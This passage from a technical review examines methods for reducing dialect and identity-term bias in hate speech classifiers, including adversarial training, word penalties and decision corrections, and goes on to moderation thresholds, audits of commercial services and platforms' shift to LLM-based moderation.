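| | | hate | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| | Blodgett | offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| | | hate | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Accuracy fell by about one point on both datasets, and macro F1 rose slightly. False positives fell with the Founta data but rose with the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. That makes the Davidson test unreliable, but it does not explain why false positives also rose on Blodgett's much larger collection. A likelier reason is that dialect predicts the label very well if nearly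 every AAE tweet in the training data is offensive. The encoder then cannot discard information about dialect without getting worse at its main task.

### How the training set changes the result

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a student project by Iftimie and Zinn (2020, posted online in 2025), supports this explanation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two versions of the Founta data, each with equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned tweets. In the first, AAE tweets were more often labeled abusive, as in the original data. In the second, both dialects had the same mix of labels.

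They tried Xia's method and a simpler one called *gradient negation*, which trains the classifier and the adversary together but reverses the adversary's corrections before they reach the encoder. With the first training set, neither method did much. RoBERTa wrongly called 8.9% of AAE tweets abusive without an adversary, and 8.7% or 8.9% with one. With the second training set, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly called abusive: AAE, White-aligned | Wrongly called hateful: AAE, White-aligned |
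|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 77.7% | 10.7%, 4.9% | 1.5%, 2.3% |
| Xia's method | 77.0% | 8.6%, 4.7% | 4.4%, 5.8% |
| Gradient negation | 74.9% | 8.6%, 5.9% | 3.4%, 3.0% |

The gap for "abusive" narrowed from 5.8 percentage points to 3.9 with one method and 2.7 with the other. But RoBERTa wrongly labelled more AAE tweets as hateful, which offset much of the benefit. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the two labels, the methods no longer helped. Equalising the mix of labels also required discarding many White-aligned tweets, and accuracy was 2.4 points lower before either method was applied.

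Their report also shows why an adversary's failure is weak evidence that dialect information is gone. The adversary's accuracy at guessing dialect fell from 83% to mostly below 35%. But the published figures imply that only about a sixth of the test tweets were in AAE, so an adversary that called every tweet AAE would score about 17%. A new detector might still find dialect information in RoBERTa's vectors.

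### AAEBERT

Okpala, Cheng and colleagues, in *AAEBERT*, applied adversarial training to BERT, BERTweet and HateBERT on eight datasets. They first continued BERT's pre-training on 1.29 million AAE tweets, which took nine days on one GPU. The resulting model, AAEBERT, labelled the dialect of the training tweets. It also supplied the adversary with a second vector for each tweet, to make the dialect easier to detect and the encoder's job of hiding it harder. The encoder and classifier trained to minimise

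classification loss − α × adversary's loss

with α set to 1. The researchers then compared the average probabilities for 999 AAE tweets and 999 White-aligned ones. These are some of the results for BERTweet:

| Training data | Class | Before: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio | After: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | hate | 9.6%, 3.8% | 2.5 | 4.4%, 4.3% | 1.0 |
| | abuse | 30.2%, 14.8% | 2.0 | 21.5%, 19.9% | 1.1 |
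| HatEval | hate | 10.7%, 5.3% | 2.0 | 26.5%, 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Davidson | offensive | 47.6%, 17.9% | 2.7 | 74.4%, 68.2% | 1.1 |

The ratios are close to 1, and Okpala and colleagues conclude that the method is effective. That is fair for the Founta data, where the averages for AAE tweets fell. On the Davidson data, the classifier became more equal by treating most tweets from both groups as offensive, so no platform could use it. Similarly, with BERT, the average for White-aligned tweets rose for 13 of the 14 classes in the eight datasets, while the average for AAE tweets fell for only six.

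The paper gives F1 scores only for the models without an adversary, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. It reports that performance dropped once α reached 0.5, while bias began to improve only at about 0.8, so every setting that reduced bias also made the classifier worse.

### Training against an identity detector

The same approach can target identity terms, with an adversary that predicts which group a comment mentions. *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) tested it with BERT on 100,000 comments from the collection that Borkan and colleagues released. Annotators had marked the groups in these comments, so the method did not depend on a dialect model's predictions.

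One method is based on the idea that a classifier may benefit from knowing that a comment mentions a group, but not which one. It adds three outputs that predict whether the comment mentions any group, what type of group it is (such as a religion), and which group it is. Training can reward or penalise the encoder for keeping each kind of information. In one version, BERT learned to detect that a group was present, while the other two outputs served as adversaries that discouraged it from keeping the group's type or identity.

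BERT's F1 for toxicity was 0.64 without correction and between 0.63 and 0.64 with the various adversaries. Masking the words most strongly associated with each group lowered it to 0.55. Part of that drop may come from the crude list of 751 words, which included "world" and "europe".

In a harder test, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested BERT on such comments. F1 was 0.57 without correction and 0.58 or 0.59 with the adversaries that targeted specific groups. They trained each version only once, so these gains could be due to chance. F1 also does not show whether the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments about religion. The version described above could still identify groups slightly better than uncorrected BERT, which suggests that the correction removed little information.

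### Penalising particular words

A more direct method is to penalise the classifier for relying on listed group words. Kennedy and colleagues measured the importance of each group word in a post by hiding it, and added a penalty to the loss that grows with that importance. BERT can still flag "I hate Muslims", but it has to learn to do so from the combination of words instead of from "Muslims" alone. In tests by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, a penalty of this kind cut the share of news texts that RoBERTa flagged by more than 30% on both Gab and Stormfront.

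The penalty seems less useful for AAE. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT with a list that included the N-word and AAE expressions like "his ass". On the Davidson data, one version of the penalty reduced the false positive rate for AAE from 31% to 25%. But the test set contained only about 13 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement is less than one tweet. On a larger mix of four datasets, the rate rose slightly, from 30% to 32%, and F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.883.

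In another method for reducing reliance on known shortcuts, Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large together with a simple model whose only input was the number of swear words in a tweet. The simple model learns what that number can predict, RoBERTa learns the rest, and only RoBERTa is kept after training. The false positive rate for harmless tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 44%, but F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Swearing is strong evidence of abuse in the Founta data, so a classifier that relies on it less makes more mistakes. When the simple model's input was the estimated dialect instead, the false positive rate for AAE fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

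### Teaching the classifier about dialect

Developers can help a classifier learn AAE better instead of hiding the dialect from it. A classifier that recognises AAE might learn that "ass" is often harmless in that dialect.

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained DeBERTaV3 to predict the dialect of a post as a second task. They used a dataset of about 45,000 posts with labels for five features: whether a post is offensive, whether any offence is intended, whether it is lewd, whether it targets a group, and whether its author belongs to that group. The model has one encoder and a separate output for each task, and training alternates between the tasks. These are the results for offensiveness, averaged over five runs:

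| Tasks learned | F1 | False positive rate, other posts | False positive rate, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 0.875 | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 0.875 | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| All five features | 0.882 | 18.1% | 33.1% |
| All five features and dialect | 0.879 | 18.9% | 35.3% |

Learning the dialect helped a model that otherwise had only one task. But learning the other four features helped more, and adding dialect to those made the result worse. The extra labels came from annotators, while the dialect labels came from a classifier that was often wrong. On a test with equal numbers of AAE and other tweets, it caught 74% of the AAE tweets and mislabelled 19% of the others. In the full Twitter collection used for that test, only 2% of tweets are in AAE, so the share of tweets labelled AAE that really were would be

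(0.02 × 0.74) / (0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.19) = 7%

The share would be higher in a dataset with more AAE, but Spliethöver and colleagues trained and tested on labels that may contain many such errors.

Halevy and colleagues built a separate classifier for AAE. A general BERT model checks each post first. If it flags the post and a dialect model identifies the post as AAE, a second BERT makes the final decision. The researchers further pre-trained this second BERT on AAE tweets and fine-tuned it only on labelled posts that the dialect model had identified as AAE. It can only cancel flags, so it cannot add false positives.

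On the Founta data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 23% to 18% with no change in F1. With only 17 harmless AAE tweets, this is again a difference of less than one tweet. When the researchers combined the hate labels from three datasets, the rate fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the system missed 80% of the hateful AAE tweets, compared with 52% for BERT alone.

Halevy and colleagues argue that some of these misses are improvements, because annotators often mislabel African American English (AAE). They read 17 AAE tweets that the system had misclassified in one test and thought the annotators were wrong about six. But the second model had also failed to flag an openly hateful tweet about Haitians that the general model had flagged, possibly because it had learned from too few examples of hate against Black people.

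The same study tested MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores of AAE and other tweets. Its average F1 on the Founta data was 0.43, compared with 0.90 for ordinary BERT. MinDiff's F1 varied so much between runs that training must have failed completely in some of them.

### Correcting the decisions

All the methods described so far require developers to retrain the classifier. Baldini and colleagues tested two corrections that change only the classifier's output. Both try to equalise recall and the false positive rate between comments that mention a topic, such as religion, and comments that do not.

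One method, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, changes some of the final yes-or-no decisions at random. Suppose recall is 80% for posts about religion and 76% for others, and the false positive rates are 15% and 5%. One way to equalise them is to cancel about 2% of the flags on posts about religion and to flag about 10% of the other posts that the classifier had passed. For posts about religion, the new rates are

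recall = 0.98 × 0.80 = 78%

false positive rate = 0.98 × 0.15 = 15%

and for other posts they are

recall = 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.24 = 78%

false positive rate = 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 15%

The classifier now meets this fairness standard, but only because it flags harmless posts about other topics three times as often as before. The method selects the changes that reduce accuracy the least, but it has no setting to allow a small fairness gap in exchange for fewer errors.

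The other method, Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores before developers apply a threshold, and lets them choose how large a gap to accept. For BERT on the Jigsaw data, it reduced the larger of the two gaps in error rates from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. The correction for religion also reduced the gap for comments about Muslims from 0.20 to 0.11 and for comments about Christians from 0.10 to 0.03. In one case, the method halved the gap for religion while lowering accuracy by 2%.

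Both corrections run on a laptop in seconds or minutes. Baldini and colleagues did not test them on dialect. To use them for that, a platform would first have to guess whether each post was in AAE.

With a prompted LLM, developers can also change the instructions, though this has had mixed results for reclaimed slurs.

### Which results depend on uncertain labels

The evidence is strongest for methods that address identity terms, because annotators can see which group a post names. For African American English, most studies rely on a statistical model to identify the dialect, on annotators who may have misjudged it, or on both.

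| Method | Dialect guesses used in training | How the study measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | no | false positives, by original labels and guessed dialect |
| Relabelling | yes | the same |
| Reweighting | no | average scores, by guessed dialect |
| Adversary for dialect | yes | false positives or average scores, by guessed dialect |
| Second classifier for AAE | yes, and also in use | false positives, by original labels and guessed dialect |
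| Dialect as a second task | yes | the same |
| Adversary for identity terms | no | F1, by original labels |
| Correcting the decisions | no | error rates, by original labels and annotated topics |

Zhou and colleagues also applied their classifiers to about 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, and compared how many tweets each classifier flagged. This test does not require guessing the dialect of the tweets or labelling their toxicity.

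| Training of RoBERTa-large | White authors | African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| With a simple dialect model | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite third | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hard third | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| All tweets, relabelled | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Training on the hard tweets worsened the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates, although it had earlier looked like the best of the automatic methods. AFLite's ratio was no better than that from training on a random third of the data. Relabelling gave the best ratio, but African American authors' tweets were still about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as the other group's. The test assumes that both groups write equally toxic tweets.

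Zhou and colleagues suggest that the automatic methods disappointed because researchers had developed them for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks, each question has one correct answer, and the shortcuts come from how people happened to write the examples. Toxicity labels are more subjective, and some of the bias is in the labels. If annotators labelled a friendly AAE tweet as abusive, a filter can drop the tweet and a penalty can make the classifier rely less on certain words, but neither corrects the label. The researchers recommend having people rather than GPT-3 translate AAE tweets, and recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label them.

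## From a score to a moderation decision

Even a classifier trained on better labels only gives each post a score. A person chooses the score above which the platform acts, and decides whether it should delete the post, warn its author or send it to a moderator. These choices affect how many harmless posts the platform removes and how much abuse it leaves up.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a score is an accurate probability that a post is hateful, removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up when the score is above

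cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a miss)

If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed hateful post, the threshold for removal should be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5.

People often start from a default threshold. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a plug-in for comment sections that rejects any comment with a Perspective score above 0.8, unless the site changes the setting. For Detoxify, a reply on the project's GitHub page suggests starting at 0.7 and adjusting it according to how much of each kind of error is acceptable.

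Perspective's scores are not probabilities of the kind the formula needs. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, Jigsaw scaled them on data in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 is accurate on such data, it means much less on a forum where only 1% of comments are toxic. The odds of 4 to 1 become

4 × 1/99 = 0.04

which is a probability of about 4%. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review.

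### When hate is rare

The same problem affects any classifier on a platform where most posts are harmless. Take a million posts, of which 1% are hateful, and a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%:

correct flags = 0.80 × 10,000 = 8,000

wrong flags = 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

Only 14% of the flagged posts are hateful, and the classifier still misses 2,000 hateful ones. On a test set that is half hateful, 94% of its flags would be correct:

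| Hateful share of a million posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 400 | 49,975 | 0.8% |

The 1% row is close to the 0.7% that Tonneau and colleagues found in random tweets. The last row uses Meta's figure of about 5 views of hate speech per 10,000 content views, from *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). Meta measured what people saw after it had removed some posts, so hate speech may have been more common among new posts.

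Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.5% and recall from 80% to 50%. In a million posts, 1% of them hateful, the classifier then flags 5,000 posts correctly and 4,950 wrongly, and misses 5,000 hateful posts instead of 2,000. For 90% of its flags to be correct at 80% recall, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

### Unequal false positive rates

Now suppose that 10% of the million posts are in AAE, that hate is equally common in AAE and other posts, and that the false positive rate is 10% for AAE and 5% for the rest:

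| | Harmless posts | Wrong flags | Share of all wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 99,000 | 9,900 | 18% |
| Other posts | 891,000 | 44,550 | 82% |

With equal rates, AAE posts would account for 10% of the wrong flags. Doubling their rate raises this to 18%, not 20%, because the total number of wrong flags also grows. If *g* is the group's share of harmless posts, its share of wrong flags is

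2g / (1 + g)

A flag on an AAE post is also less reliable. Of the 10,700 flagged AAE posts, 800 (7%) are hateful, compared with 14% of other flagged posts. A moderator who trusts every flag equally will therefore make more mistakes on AAE posts.

Raising the threshold for everyone reduces wrong flags in both groups, but it may not close the gap between them. In Ghimire's audit, toxic-bert flagged a larger share of African American English (AAE) tweets at nearly every threshold.

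### The HateBench rerun

A threshold that works well overall can fail for one group. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 test of hate speech detectors on LLM-written texts about 34 identity groups, setting each detector's threshold to maximise its F1. On the original texts, Perspective had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.87. But for texts about gay people, it flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so 15% of its flags were correct. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". All the other detectors except BERT-HateXplain, a BERT model fine-tuned on the HateXplain data, had similar trouble with these texts.

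Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they analysed the original study's results. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. BERT-HateXplain was the only detector without the problem, even though its new threshold was much lower than the original one and should have produced more false positives. Perspective's overall F1 was almost the same as in the original study (0.819 and 0.821).

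The counts are also odd because Perspective supposedly flagged 595 texts about gay people, but the team generated only 486 for each group, and the original study only 324. The figures may come from a collection of human-written comments that the study also used, or from a mistake in sorting texts by group. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how biased Perspective is.

In the rerun, Detoxify's F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, but F1 for Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model dropped steeply on either side of the best value. Platforms should not copy these thresholds, because about 46% of the original texts were hateful. When hate is that common, a low threshold produces few wrong flags for each correct one.

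### What platforms use

Companies rarely publish which models they use, but some information about Perspective is public. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that Jigsaw added ten languages on December 9, 2021, using a new multilingual transformer. It processes bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it less sensitive to misspellings. Jigsaw had also tried convolutional networks and BERT-type models for these languages, but they were too inaccurate, too biased or too slow. A multilingual BERT further pre-trained on online comments had a slightly higher AUC in English than the new model (0.982 against 0.977), but a much lower average across 12 languages (0.840 against 0.919).

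English and the other older languages kept their existing models at the time. Jigsaw planned to switch them later, but it is unclear whether recent English scores come from the new design. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw retrained its models without publishing a list of changes. They describe a test in which a later version of Perspective rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A forum that kept the same threshold could therefore have started removing different comments.

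Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users included the *New York Times*. It is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. The Perspective team cites reduced demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers users no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them.

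In November 2020, Meta announced that it had deployed XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa, to improve its hate speech classifiers on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2020). Running large encoders on billions of posts took a lot of computation, so Meta also developed Linformer, a transformer designed to need less. A system called RIO helped the classifiers learn from current posts instead of only a fixed dataset. Meta said that these classifiers automatically reviewed everything people uploaded to the two platforms.

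Meta's *investing in technology* (2022) still listed XLM-R, Linformer and RIO. Meta plans to replace its current methods only gradually, so it may well still use encoders, but this is an inference. The biases that researchers found in public RoBERTa models may not apply to Meta's models, which had different training data and thresholds.

There is indirect evidence that forums use toxic-bert or related models. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a module that could automatically flag posts with toxicity scores above a chosen threshold. Its models were called "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual". Detoxify uses the same three names, so the module probably used Detoxify's models, of which "original" is toxic-bert. Discourse recommended "unbiased" over "original" to reduce bias from the training data. With Perspective closing, participants on Discourse's support forum now recommend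 LLM-based moderation.

### Audits of commercial services

Outside researchers can test a commercial service without knowing how it works by sending it labelled texts and comparing its output with the labels. *Lost in Moderation* tested five services this way between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. Its four datasets had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the false positive rate and the share of hateful texts missed for three of these datasets: online comments from Civil Comments, short posts from HateXplain, and mostly machine-generated, implicit hate from ToxiGen.

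| Service | Civil Comments: false positives, missed | HateXplain: false positives, missed | ToxiGen: false positives, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5%, 8.1% | 44.2%, 20.0% | 7.2%, 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4%, 1.8% | 76.8%, 4.0% | 39.1%, 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4%, 28.1% | 61.2%, 10.3% | 16.4%, 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1%, 25.6% | 41.1%, 8.9% | 5.6%, about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3%, 20.9% | 42.3%, 20.6% | 1.2%, 75.4% |

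The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33.2% of the hate on ToxiGen, but the service's accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54%. This report uses the 54% figure.

No service did well on all three datasets. All five flagged more than 40% of the harmless HateXplain posts, and most missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset, so the test data may resemble Perspective's training data.

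Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than the model. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.83, although its accuracy was only 62%. It usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them and also produced more false positives.

The audit also tested pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. It replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, which gave 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the average score in every service. The word "gay" had a particularly large effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average. Words for Latino and Asian people had little effect or lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

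Two researchers read samples totalling 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 15% to 27% of the false positives for four of the services, but only 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%. The researchers thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives were actually hateful, so the published error rates are approximate. The services may also have changed since 2024.

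### Human review and appeals

Platforms can send flagged posts to moderators instead of deleting them. *Lost in Moderation* describes a compromise in which software handles the clear cases and people review posts with scores near the threshold. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes a similar division of work in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. It says that classifiers on social media decide which posts to leave up, take down or send for review.

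Human review can correct many wrong flags, but it takes a lot of work. In the example with a million posts, moderators would have to check 57,500 flags, which would take about 480 hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose they judge 90% of the hateful posts and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. They would remove 7,200 hateful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 41% of the removals would still be mistakes. Moderators would see the 2,000 hateful posts that the classifier missed only if users reported them.

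Moderators may also trust the classifier too much or misread AAE in the same way as the annotators who labelled its training data. In either case, their review would leave much of the dialect gap in place.

Appeals let users supply context that neither the classifier nor the moderator had. The Oversight Board (2024) argues that users should be told why their post was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. It also argues that they should be able to explain, for example, that the post was satire or condemned the hate it quoted. Such explanations could help with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. But an appeal comes after the removal, and it helps only people who know about the process and use it.

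The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, made eight recommendations in July 2026. It wants automation to help moderators but not replace them, and it wants people to decide appeals promptly. It also calls for regular bias audits, especially for marginalised groups and languages with little training data, and opposes laws that force platforms to automate moderation.

EFF cites leaked Meta documents as an example of over-removal. According to these documents, Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the detectors deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure is also for terrorism detection rather than hate speech detection.

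Human review also has drawbacks. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators, who are often badly paid, from looking at disturbing material that harms their mental health. But the people who label such material to train AI face similar conditions.

### The move to LLMs

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing tools built on LLMs. Meta says it will deploy each system only after that system has consistently outperformed current methods.

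The published test results are promising but do not cover hate speech. For example, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. None of these figures measures how the systems treat AAE, reclaimed slurs or counter-speech.

Meta says people will continue to play a key role in high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. EFF recommends that people also decide appeals about individual posts, but Meta does not say whether they will.

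In October, the Oversight Board announced a study of LLM-based moderation systems in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board expects that LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns of bias, invented information, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board has confidential early access to Meta's LLM-based system but has not yet published results. It asked the public, among other things, how platforms should choose which posts to send to human reviewers and how appeals should work.

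### Removed speech and abuse left up

Meta's January 2025 policy change shows why counting wrong removals is not enough. The company loosened its hate speech rules and reduced automated scanning for less severe violations. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. The drop could reflect looser rules, weaker detection or both.

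Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's moderation mistakes fell by half, but that bullying, harassment and violent content increased on Facebook. Fewer mistakes benefit people whose posts would otherwise have disappeared, but a platform can reduce wrong removals simply by removing less.

Meta later reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Social Media Today. These figures measure average precision across many kinds of content, so precision can be much lower for one group's posts. They also don't count abuse that Meta missed.

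The evidence on how much hate people now see is weaker. In UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, 72% of 7,000 surveyed users said they saw more hate against protected groups, and over a quarter said they had been targets of hate or harassment. The respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, and the groups behind the survey oppose Meta's changes, so the percentages may not apply to users in general.

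Abusive posts that stay online can do severe harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an Amnesty International report on the conflict in northern Ethiopia. The report found that Meta's moderation had failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans, while Meta's algorithms spread such posts further.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, also tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful texts from similar harmless ones. They found that if an audit reports only false positives, a system can appear to handle a language well when it handles it badly. In the extreme case, a classifier that flags nothing in a language has a false positive rate of zero there but misses all the hate.
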